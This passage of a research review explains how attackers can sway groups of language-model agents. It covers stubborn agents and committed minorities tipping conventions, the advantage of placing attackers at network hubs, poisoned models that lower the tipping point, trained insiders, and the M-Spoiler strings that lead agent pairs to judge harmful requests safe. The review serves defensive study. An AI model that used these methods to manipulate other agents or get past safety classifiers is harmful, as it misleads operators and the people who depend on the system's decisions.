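| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 |

Genuine reasons reduced the effect of the attack from 14 points to 3, but they also made the agents dismiss more alerts in the first place. These groups were so close to the threshold that five of the six crossed it even without attackers. Random words gave the best protection against capture, but they aren't a practical defence. In an earlier comparison of eight runs, visible reasons delayed capture from round 12 to round 31, but in this one capture came at about the same time whether reasons were visible or hidden.

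### Recovery after the attackers leave

Magistrali and Shani also waited until six attackers had captured a group and then tried three remedies, with four runs of each.

| Remedy | Dismissals at the end | Runs within 5 points of their own starting rate | Runs captured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the attackers with new honest agents | 52.2% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Make the attackers honest, with memories from the captured group | 54.6% | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
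| Remove the attackers | 53.5% | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

On average, the groups returned to roughly their rate before the attack, and every group left the captured state within nine rounds. The relapses after removal came about fifty rounds later. Those groups had only six agents left, and the researchers watched them the longest, so random variation may explain the relapses.

The length of the attack made little difference. Groups attacked for five rounds ended at 52.9% after the researchers replaced the attackers, and groups attacked for thirty rounds ended at 53.1%. But in eight further runs, where new agents replaced the attackers after capture, the average never stayed close to its starting level for five rounds in a row. Magistrali and Shani called that result inconclusive.

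The fitted curve may explain the recovery. Its slope is at most 0.904, which is five times the largest step between neighbouring values of g(d). A curve whose slope is below 1 everywhere has only one resting point, so the group can settle only there once the attackers are gone.

This argument is not conclusive, because the uncertainty interval for the bound runs from 0.783 to 1.021. The largest step depends on agents that remembered five dismissals, and the records contained only 185 such decisions. However, the estimate of 0.904 is an upper limit on the slope, and the slope without attackers peaked at about 0.61 within the range of dismissal rates that the curve can produce. If the bound were slightly above 1, recovery would no longer be guaranteed, but that would not show that the group can lock in.

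The bound also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among its answers. Magistrali and Shani used 0.7. Recalculating the curve for lower temperatures raises the bound to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2, because each agent then follows its slight leanings more consistently. Agents with less random answers might therefore recover less reliably, but Magistrali and Shani did not run any groups at those settings.

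### Groups that lock in

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports many groups that did not recover. In the experiments, one agent at a time saw a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and chose which of two opinions to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs.

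They measured the balance of opinion on a scale where m is +1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. Almost all the response functions followed the same formula for the probability of choosing the first opinion:

P(m) = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the others, and h is its own bias. A group of such agents comes to rest when:

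m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Without a bias, the slope of this curve at an even split is β. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proves that the even split becomes unstable when β passes 1. The group then moves towards one opinion or the other. Physicists use the same equation to describe how a magnet can stay magnetised after the outside field is gone.

A group with a bias can still lock in on the opinion that its members like less. This requires β to be greater than 1 and the bias to be small enough:

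|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with that bias becomes undecided when about 63% of the others oppose its preferred opinion. The group can stay locked in if a smaller majority is enough to make agents undecided, but if it takes a larger one, their own preference eventually brings the group back to that opinion.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for lock-in with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. For example, Gemma agents that started evenly split always came to favour gender self-identification over biological sex classification, but when about 90% of them started out favouring biological sex classification, that majority held in almost every run. They returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting point.

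De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to groups of 50 and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents were enough to change the group's opinion permanently, while even 225 had only a temporary effect on the energy question. An attacker therefore gains more from choosing a question on which the agents have weak preferences than from adding more stubborn agents.

Their equations also give the critical ratio of stubborn agents to ordinary ones. For β = 2 and no bias, the ratio is about 0.19, so ten stubborn agents could tip fifty ordinary ones. In some cases, fewer than 10% were enough. Because agents respond to the opinions they see, a few attackers that post more often than others could have the same effect as a larger number. A different calculation applies when agents meet in pairs and have to agree on a name or [convention](#).

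These experiments presented each opinion as a short label, with no evidence to consider and no task to complete. They show that agents can stay on a side they would not have chosen from an even start, but results on opinions about topics like gun policy don't establish that agents would persist in an error about a security alert.

### What decides between recovery and lock-in

The two teams' results are compatible. Magistrali and Shani used Llama 3.1 8B, and De Marzo and colleagues found no lock-in with that model on the gender question. Its majority force was weaker than that of larger models, generally. Magistrali and Shani's agents also remembered five recent partners, which gives a noisy impression of the group and tends to make an agent's response less steep, whereas De Marzo's agents saw everyone's opinion at once. De Marzo's team used a temperature of 0.2, but found little difference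 between 0.1 and 0.5.

A group can also lock in a belief because agents give up beliefs less readily than they adopt them. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how agents adopt beliefs and how they give them up separately, using claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They gradually added committed believers to groups of 30 agents and then removed them. Once the group had accepted a claim, it kept believing it after all the committed believers were gone.

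The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was widest for implausible claims. Agents resisted these claims at first but, once persuaded, held on to them almost as firmly as to plausible ones. The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B and was repeated on Mistral 7B. Its prompt told agents that they already held the belief, so the result probably applies best to agents that keep their conclusions in long-term notes. By contrast, in Magistrali and Shani's experiment, five new meetings were enough to push all the old choices out of an agent's memory.

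Removing the attackers is therefore enough if the group has only one resting point. If it has two, the operator also has to move enough agents back across the unstable point, for example by clearing their memories or adding honest agents that do not change their position.

### How strongly other models respond

Magistrali and Shani could not repeat their forecast with other model families. The Qwen, Phi and Gemma models they screened usually dismissed a given alert either almost every time or almost never, which left no borderline case to study. This suggests that whether an alert is borderline depends as much on the model as on the alert, but it does not show that these models are immune.

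Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how more recent models respond to their neighbours' opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. When one neighbour's opinion changed by 10 points, an agent's own opinion moved by between 1.5 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 4.3 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro), which correspond to slopes of 0.15 and 0.43. With five neighbours, the slope rose from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. Taken as slopes of F, 0.42 and 0.67 would give multipliers of 1.7 and 3.

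But the slope changed again when the neighbours wrote arguments instead of numbers. Claude and GPT-5.5 moved about a fifth of the way towards the group, while DeepSeek, which had followed a single neighbour most readily, hardly moved. Yang also used the tests with one neighbour to predict which groups would reach agreement, but they ranked the models in the wrong order. A multiplier measured in one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another.

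Yang also shows that feedback can strengthen a model's prior beliefs. If each agent is pulled towards its own prior belief with constant strength η and follows others with strength γ, that belief has a weight of η / (1 − γ) in the group's final opinion, so the same multiplier, 1 / (1 − γ), applies. Groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents rejected the claim that the Earth is flat whatever opinions they started with. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents settled near the average of their starting opinions, so an attacker who controlled those opinions would have controlled the outcome.

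The members of a group can agree because they share a bias, rather than because they influence each other. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid where each saw only its four neighbours' answers of "yes" or "no". In all three small models tested, a built-in preference for one answer outweighed the neighbours' influence. At the lowest temperature, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B was 2.8 on a scale where each neighbour counted for 0.35, so even four opposing neighbours would rarely change its answer. Changing a few agents in such a group would have little effect.

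The number of contacts an agent has also affects whether it copies them. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents running on Mistral 7B whether to share a political post. An agent almost never shared the post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the content. Forecasts that used only the percentage of contacts who had shared the post got its spread wrong, while those that also used the number of contacts closely matched full simulations of 1,000 agents. An operator who measures F in a small team therefore cannot assume that it applies to agents with hundreds of contacts.

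It is unclear whether better models will amplify nudges less. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended unfamiliar songs one after another, seeing how many recommendations each song already had. Across 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that chose independently did. In a similar experiment with people, later choices corrected early accidents in 15 of 16 groups, but groups of agents showed no consistent correction.

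In Hashemi's experiment, models that scored higher on general benchmarks followed the crowd less. Models that reasoned before answering also generally followed it less than models that didn't. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models followed the majority more, but they ran their models with little or no reasoning. Both findings could be true if larger models detect a majority more reliably and reasoning helps them decide whether to follow it.

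## How few committed agents can overturn a convention

A convention is a shared choice that agents follow mainly because the others do. The triage agents, for example, could mark unfinished cases either "open" or "pending", and either label works as long as they all use the same one. An attacker may still care which label they use, for instance because an automatic clean-up deletes "pending" cases after a day. Enough committed agents that keep using the attacker's preferred label can change the convention without any arguments or hidden instructions.

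### Why a settled convention resists change

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same word for something. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a version with two words. Each agent keeps a list that contains one word or both, and every encounter has the same steps:

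1. The simulation picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, choosing at random if it has both.
3. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete the other word from their lists.
4. If the listener does not have it, the listener adds it.

Committed agents take part in the same way but never change their lists.

Suppose every ordinary agent says "open" when a few committed agents start saying "pending". An agent that hears "pending" once adds it to its list alongside "open". If it next hears "open", which is likely while most agents still say it, it deletes "pending". To switch completely, an agent has to hear "pending" roughly twice in a row. The chance of that is about 1 in 400 if 5% of messages are "pending", but about 1 in 25 if 20% are. A new word therefore spreads very slowly while it is rare and much faster once it is common.

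Xie and colleagues put this into equations. Let p be the share of committed agents, n_A the share of ordinary agents that have only the new word, n_B the share that have only the old one, and n_AB the share that have both. The share with only the old word then changes at the rate:

dn_B/dt = −(n_A + p) · n_B + n_AB · n_B + n_AB²

The first term covers agents that hear the new word and add it to their lists. The other two, on balance, cover agents that drop the new word after an encounter. If p is below about 9.8%, the gains and losses can balance, and the old word survives. Just below this critical mass, 65% of all agents still have only the old word, but just above it, the gains and losses cannot balance and every ordinary agent ends up with the new word.

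The time needed to overturn a convention also changes abruptly at the critical mass. Below it, a run of chance encounters will still eventually tip any finite group, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the size of a large group roughly squares the wait. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

The critical mass seems to be higher among people. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people, in ten groups, to agree on a name for a face in an online game. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added bots that always used a different one. The bots' share ranged from 15% to 35%. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*,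 put the critical mass in that experiment at 25%. That estimate is rough because the experiment had only ten groups. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a theoretical range of 10–40% for versions of the naming game in which individuals differ in how committed they are.

### A worked example with five memories

A simpler game makes it possible to calculate the critical mass by hand. In the model that Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analysed, only the listener learns from an encounter. It stores the speaker's word, forgets its oldest memory, and says whichever word is most common in its memory when its turn comes to speak. Suppose the triage agents each remember five messages, so an ordinary agent says "pending" if at least three of the five did. If a share r of all messages say "pending", the probability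 of this is:

Φ(r) = 10r³(1 − r)² + 5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵

Φ is the group's response function. If a share c of the agents are committed to "pending", the group comes to rest when:

r = c + (1 − c) · Φ(r)

The results below come from solving this equation for a group that starts with "open". They illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real system.

| Committed agents | Ordinary agents say "pending" if they remember it | Share of messages that end up saying "pending" |
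|---|---|---|
| 3% | At least three times in five | 3% |
| 10% | At least three times in five | 11% |
| 15% | At least three times in five | 20% |
| 25% | At least three times in five | 100% |
| None | At least twice in five | 0% |
| 3% | At least twice in five | 100% |

Under the three-in-five rule, the critical mass is about 16.5% committed agents. There is little warning as their share approaches this level. With 15% committed agents, the ordinary agents say "pending" in less than 6% of their own messages, but with 17%, they all end up saying it.

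The last two rows show how an attacker could combine two small changes. Suppose a poisoned model makes the agents switch after two "pending" messages in five instead of three. Their behavior doesn't change as long as everyone says "open", so a test without committed agents would find nothing wrong. But the critical mass falls from 16.5% to about 2.9%. In a team of twenty, the attacker would need one committed agent instead of four, although chance matters more in such a small team than the equation allows for. If only half of the ordinary agents run on the poisoned model, the critical mass is about 6%.

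A nudge can also help the attacker without changing the switching rule. Suppose each ordinary agent says "pending" one time in ten, whatever it remembers. The critical mass then falls to about 7%, because these messages affect listeners in the same way as messages from committed agents. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) gave agents in the original game built-in tendencies and found something similar. A critical mass still existed, but the tendencies could change which word won.

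A convention is harder to overturn when agents have longer memories. In Wyse and Foxall's model, any committed minority eventually wins if agents remember only one message, so there is no critical mass. The critical mass is 11% when agents remember three messages, 24% for eleven and 31% for twenty-five, and it approaches 50% as memory grows. The difference between 10% in the classical theory and 25% among people could therefore partly reflect how much past experience people take into account.

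### Language models in the naming game

Flint Ashery and colleagues had language models play the game. Most of their experiments used groups of 24 agents running on the same model. Agents were paired at random, and each picked a letter without seeing its partner's choice. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained these rules and the agent's last five encounters, but not the fact that it belonged to a group. Even with ten letters to choose from, the groups settled on a single one, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds.

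Groups settled on some letters far more often than chance would predict. When the only choices were Q and M, a single agent with an empty memory picked each about half the time. Yet groups of Llama 3 70B or Llama 3.1 70B agents settled on M in all 40 runs, and groups of Llama 2 70B agents did so in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.

The bias came from how agents reacted to their first few encounters. When a Llama 3.1 agent picked one letter and failed to match, then switched to the other and failed again, it picked M next 55% of the time if it had started with Q and 85% of the time if it had started with M. These figures would add up to 100% if the model treated the letters alike. As with the triage alerts, a test of single agents with empty memories would miss this bias.

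To measure the critical mass, Flint Ashery and colleagues started each group with the same single letter in every agent's memory, then added agents committed to the other letter.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
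| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q on their own. A critical mass of 67% means that even a majority of committed agents could fail. The differences between models are approximate. The Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and each result comes from three to ten runs. The other three models had 30 rounds to switch, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

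The group's existing tendency towards or away from the attacker's letter often mattered as much as the model. It also affects recovery, since one committed agent could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but moving it back would take six. Removing the attacker would not restore Q, because the new convention is also stable.

### Why hubs are the cheapest place to attack

In all these experiments any agent could meet any other, whereas most working agents deal with a limited set of others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured the critical mass on networks of 10,000 agents. Running that many live agents would have cost too much, so they simulated them with lookup tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. With two words and a memory of up to five encounters,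 an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. For each state, the table gives the model's probability of picking each word, and a simulated agent picks its word with those probabilities. Flint and colleagues found that simulations with these tables closely matched groups of live models.

Passaro and colleagues compared four network topologies. In one, every agent could meet every other, and in another, each had exactly four randomly chosen contacts. In the remaining two, every agent had at least four contacts and some had more. One of these spread contacts almost evenly, with an average of 4.8 per agent. The other was the most uneven of the four, with an average of 8.6 and a few hubs that had up to 100. The researchers used populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents to study how conventions form, and populations of 10,000 to study the attacks.

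They tested eleven pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "short" and "tall". In each test, the ordinary agents started out agreed on one word, and the committed agents always used the other. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that tipped the population in at least half of 200 runs. The medians across models and words were:

| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | Nearly even network |
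|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In every condition, an attack through hubs needed no more committed agents than one through random agents, which needed no more than one through the least connected agents. But the critical mass varied widely around the medians. On the most uneven network, the average critical mass for hubs was 9.0%, more than three times the median. With Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the less favoured word in six of nine pairs, while 27 conditions across the experiments required at least 95% of the agents to be committed.

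Hubs are cheap to attack because they send more messages. Each encounter in the simulation uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many contacts takes part in ten times as many encounters. On the most uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 contacts each, compared with an average of 8.6. Their share of all messages is therefore:

0.025 × 55 / 8.6 ≈ 16%

When the committed agents are chosen at random, the 16% needed to overturn the convention send about 16% of the messages. When they are the agents with the fewest contacts, the 35% needed have just over four contacts each and send between 16% and 17% of the messages. The critical mass is almost the same for all three positions when measured in messages instead of agents. On the nearly even network, the same calculation gives about 13% for each position. The calculation relies on medians and may not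 hold for every model and word, but it suggests that an operator should ask what share of the messages an attacker could send. This is consistent with the point by De Marzo and colleagues that a minority can make up for its size by posting more.

Hubs also tend to agree on a convention before other agents do, again mostly because they have more encounters. On the most uneven network, the least connected agents typically took about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach the same success rate. But by that point the hubs had had about eight times as many encounters, so they needed more experience than the least connected agents to reach it.

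### How the network itself changes the outcome

Having fewer contacts usually made a population's convention easier to overturn, even when committed agents were placed at random. For Phi-4, the median critical mass for replacing the favoured word was 28.8% when every agent could meet every other and 12.8% when each had four contacts. For GPT-4o, it fell from 16.6% to 12.2%. A likely reason is that committed agents can make up half or more of a small neighbourhood. If 13% of agents are committed and each agent has four random contacts, about 8% of agents have at least two committed contacts. These agents hear the new word at least half the time and can pass it on to their other neighbours.

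This effect is not universal, since Llama's critical mass for the favoured word rose from 23.7% to 30.7% with four contacts. Zhang (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, had earlier shown that sparse networks change the critical mass in the classical naming game. An operator who measures the critical mass in a small team where everyone talks to everyone could therefore overestimate how well a larger, sparser system would resist.

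Changing which agents could meet reversed the winning word in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, but it did so without any committed agents. For example, 1,000 simulated GPT-4o agents chose "she" over "he" in 95% of runs when they could all meet one another, and larger populations always did. When each agent had four contacts, populations of 100,000 chose "he" every time. An attacker who controls how agents find their partners might therefore be able to change a convention without controlling any of the agents.

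### From word games to real work

Labels such as "open" or "pending" resemble the words in these games, as do many other choices agents make to work together, such as which file format to use, which tool to try first or what an empty field means. Deciding whether a login is an intrusion is different, because the logs contain evidence and, as Magistrali and Shani found, a clear rule can make agents hard to sway. The critical masses from word games should therefore not be used to estimate how many agents it would take to hide an obvious break-in.

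The simulated agents also cannot ask a partner why it uses a word or recognise a neighbour that never switches words, either of which could help them defend themselves. The extracted tables record a model's responses to one prompt, which has it answer before giving its reasons. A newer model that reasons first might notice the pattern, or might follow the majority more consistently. The models in both sets of experiments are several generations old, and each population used only one model.

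The reward for matching could make the agents unusually willing to conform, but it is probably not the only cause of tipping points. De Marzo and colleagues offered no such reward. When they gradually shifted their groups from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other and back again, the groups generally tipped close to where the theory predicted from each model's majority force and bias. This supports the idea that there is a threshold one can estimate in advance, at least for questions of opinion.

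Other simplifications may make the attack look harder than it is. Real agents often have more than two options. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) reports that a smaller committed minority is enough when the other agents hold more diverse opinions. An attacker might therefore do better by acting before a convention has formed or by first encouraging disagreement about it.

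Attackers may also be able to move around. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents that can swap places with their neighbours. Ordinary agents stay in place and adopt the convention they have seen most often around them. In many configurations the whole population eventually switched to the committed agents' convention, and more movement made this happen faster. The simulated agents followed simple rules and were not language models, but an attacker's agent that keeps joining new conversations could eventually overturn a convention that it could not overturn by staying with the same few partners.

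The percentages are unlikely to carry over to working systems, since they changed with the model, the word, the length of memory and the network. The advantage of hubs is more likely to carry over, because it held for all four models and requires only that agents respond to what they hear and that some agents are heard more often than others. Hubs in the simulations used the same single words as the other agents, but a coordinating agent in a real system can also give instructions and decide what other agents see, so its influence could be greater than its share of the messages suggests.

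## What one stubborn or optimised agent can do to a group

In the naming game, a single committed agent can only repeat a word, and it rarely does much to change a settled convention. An agent in a discussion can also give reasons, answer objections and claim that the others already agree. The question under discussion may also have a right answer that the attacker wants the group to miss. Most experiments on such discussions use four to eight agents, so a single attacker is a sizeable minority.

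### How agents combine their own views with others'

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people's opinions change when they influence one another. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to groups of language models. An agent's belief in the next round is a weighted average of three things:

bᵢ(t + 1) = g · sᵢ + (1 − g) · a · bᵢ(t) + (1 − g)(1 − a) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · bⱼ(t)

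The first term is the pull of the agent's first belief, sᵢ, which it formed before hearing from anyone. This pull acts in every round, with its strength set by the attachment g. The second term is the agent's current belief, bᵢ(t), and the retention a sets how much of the remaining weight it receives. The last term is the neighbours' influence, where agent i gives neighbour j's belief the weight wᵢⱼ and these weights add up to 1.

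Suppose a triage agent first put the chance that a login was harmless at 20% and now puts it at 40%, while its colleagues average 90%. If g is 0.3 and a is 0.5, its next estimate is 6% + 14% + 31.5% = 51.5%.

### One attacker that never changes its mind

Suppose all the honest agents start at 0, meaning they are certain that the login is an intrusion, and one attacker stays at 1. Retention is zero, and every honest agent gives the attacker weight w and its honest colleagues the rest. The honest agents then always share the same belief, x, which stops changing when:

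x = (1 − g) · [w + (1 − w) · x]

Solving for x gives:

x = (1 − g)w / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − w)]

| Attachment g | Weight w of the attacker | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 |

An agent that treats its colleagues equally gives each one a weight of 0.2 if it has five and 0.02 if it has fifty. In the first row, the attacker directly moves the honest agents by 0.18, and their influence on one another increases the shift to 0.64. The multiplier is about 3.6, as given by the earlier formula 1 / (1 − s), with s equal to (1 − g)(1 − w).

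If the honest agents have no attachment to their first belief, they eventually adopt the attacker's belief completely, however little weight the attacker has, because nothing pulls them back. But with a weight of 0.02, they need 35 rounds to move more than halfway to the attacker's belief, and many discussions end long before that.

With some attachment, the honest agents pass the halfway point only if w is greater than g / (1 − g). For g = 0.1 the attacker needs a weight above about 0.11, and for g = 0.5 or more no weight is enough. Retention also helps the honest agents resist. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 in the first row lowers the long-run belief from 0.64 to 0.47, because it weakens the neighbours' pull but not the pull of the first belief. If g is 0, however, retention only delays the takeover.

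Attachment also determines whether the group recovers. Once the attacker leaves, the honest agents' belief in the falsehood shrinks by a fraction g each round, so with g = 0.1 it halves in about seven rounds. With g = 0, they keep the belief they had when the attacker left.

The attacker's position also changes the result. In a star network, one hub talks to all the other agents, called leaves, and the leaves talk only to the hub. If the attacker is the hub, each leaf hears only the attacker and settles at 1 − g, however many leaves there are. An attacker that is a leaf has to convince the hub first, and the hub also listens to the honest leaves. Abedini and colleagues proved that, when the honest agents are equally susceptible, an attacker always has the most influence as a hub, less in a network where every agent talks to every other, and the least as a leaf.

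### Testing the formula on language models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool for a request. In the main experiments, five honest agents and one attacker answered each question alone, then discussed it for ten rounds. Each agent reported its belief as a probability for every option. The attacker's prompt gave it a random wrong answer to defend as its own view and told it to be stubborn and persuasive.

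The attacker could not alter other agents' instructions or the network, and its model was as capable as theirs. *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a notice on the German science news service idw, describes how a company could configure its agent to push decisions in its own favour when agents from several companies work together. Samira Abedini explains in the notice that such an agent "simply uses the regular communication channels between the agents".

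To measure the attacker's success, the researchers took questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. They then counted the honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The table compares the averages over all models and conditions with the formula's predictions for six agents that weight their neighbours equally and have no retention. The predictions are average beliefs and the measurements are shares of agents, so only their order is comparable.

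| Attacker's position | Predicted belief, g = 0.1 | Predicted belief, g = 0.5 | Honest agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.90 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Fully connected network | 0.64 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.47 | 0.08 | 24% |

One of the leaf attacks shows how a change spreads through the hub. The question was which tool could send a text message, and five Gemini agents correctly chose the one named after text messages. The attacker argued that the obvious name was a trap and the right tool was petFood. The hub switched to petFood in the first round of discussion, and the four honest leaves followed in the second.

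Adding honest agents generally reduced the attacker's success, but it helped least when the attacker was the hub. This matches the formula, in which a hub's influence on each leaf does not depend on the number of leaves.

The model also fitted the course of the discussions well. When Abedini and colleagues chose the weights that best matched all ten rounds, the model accounted for 85–98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the type of question. When they used only the first seven rounds to predict the last three, it accounted for 77–97%.

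These figures are less impressive than they sound. Beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have done well. The prompts probably explain some of the fit, because they told highly agreeable agents to shift their belief by 70–80% when a peer gave reasons, which is close to the kind of rule the formula describes. The researchers also fitted the weights to discussions where the attack had already begun. Magistrali and Shani's forecast for triage agents was a harder test in this respect, since it used only records from before the attack.

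### When agreeable agents resist better

According to the formula, more agreeable agents are always easier to mislead, but the results for individual models do not always match this. The table shows the share of honest agents misled on the common-sense questions when their prompts made them moderately persuasive.

| Model | Attacker is the hub, honest agents highly agreeable | Attacker is the hub, moderately agreeable | Fully connected, highly agreeable | Fully connected, moderately agreeable |
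|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 34% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 58% | 28% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61% | 30% | 46% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 56% | 92% | 25% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 90% | 89% | 61% | 70% |

When the attacker was the hub, highly agreeable agents were easier to mislead in every model, though the difference was tiny for Ministral. In the fully connected network, highly agreeable GPT-OSS and GPT-5 mini agents resisted slightly better than moderately agreeable ones, probably because each agent there hears from four honest agents and one attacker, so going along with the majority keeps it on the right answer. The formula doesn't capture this because it averages beliefs with fixed weights, which always gives a lone dissenter some influence. An agent that follows majorities may ignore the dissenter completely, as in the S-shaped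 response functions that De Marzo and colleagues measured.

In the same network, by contrast, the attacker misled 92% of highly agreeable Gemini agents. They may have responded more to the attacker's insistence than to the number of agents on each side. An operator therefore cannot tell from an instruction such as "be agreeable" whether it will protect the group or make it more vulnerable.

### Attacking a group through the one model an attacker knows

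Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, considered an attacker who has no agent in the group but can add a short string to the text the group has to judge. The attacker also has a copy of the model behind just one of the agents. The paper's method, M-Spoiler, simulates a debate between this model and a stubborn version of the same model to search for a string that misleads the model even when another agent objects.

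In the main test, agents had to decide whether a request was harmful or safe. The attack succeeded if both agents in a pair, or the majority in a larger group, called a harmful request safe. Liu and colleagues optimised the strings on Qwen2, then paired it with other models. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with Llama 3, 58% with Llama 2, 20% with Mistral and 8% with Vicuna. An existing method that optimised strings without simulating a debate reached 73% with Llama 3 and 26% with Llama 2. Simulating a debate helped considerably, but success still depended mostly on how easily the other model could be swayed.

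The attack weakened as the researchers added more Llama 3 agents to a single Qwen2 agent:

| Agents in the group | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 65% | 35% | 22% | 14% | 9% |

The fall probably reflects the known model's shrinking share of the group more than the group's size. In another test, Liu and colleagues kept that share at one third, with Llama 2 as the known model. The attack's success rate rose from 57.5% with three agents to 72.5% with fifteen. An attacker who knows a widely used model could therefore still influence large groups, which is another drawback of running many agents on the same few models. Without a copy of any model in the group, the attacker succeeded only 4–6% of the time.

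Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now several generations old, although the attack also succeeded 90% of the time when the partner was the larger Llama 3 70B. The prompts for most tasks limited each agent to about fifteen words of reasoning, which left little room to expose a bad argument. Liu and colleagues showed the misled agents' answers to ten people, who almost never agreed that the harmful requests were safe. On a subtler task, judging whether two questions meant the same thing, these people agreed with about 30% of the wrong answers.

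### An insider that learns how the group reacts

The attackers in Abedini's experiments followed a fixed prompt. A research group at Tulane University instead trained an insider, using a second model that predicts how the honest agents will respond. Practising against these predictions takes fewer resources than practising on the real group and is less likely to attract attention.

The first version of the trained insider achieved little. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which three honest GPT-4o agents start at random numbers from 0 to 20 and have ten rounds to settle on the same one. They agreed in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% with an insider that was only given a hostile prompt, and 83% with the trained insider. With 500 games for each attacker, the gap between the two insiders could easily be chance. Across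 ten mixtures of stubborn, suggestible and neutral agents, the trained insider did more damage than the prompted one in five and less in the other five. It chose only its number and took its messages from a template, so it could hardly persuade anyone.

Six months later, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) let the insider write its own arguments. The honest agents now ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, and agreed less often to begin with. In the number game, the trained insider reduced their success rate from 46% to 14%. An insider that simply chose the end of the scale farthest from the others reduced it to 24%, so a large part of the damage required no persuasion.

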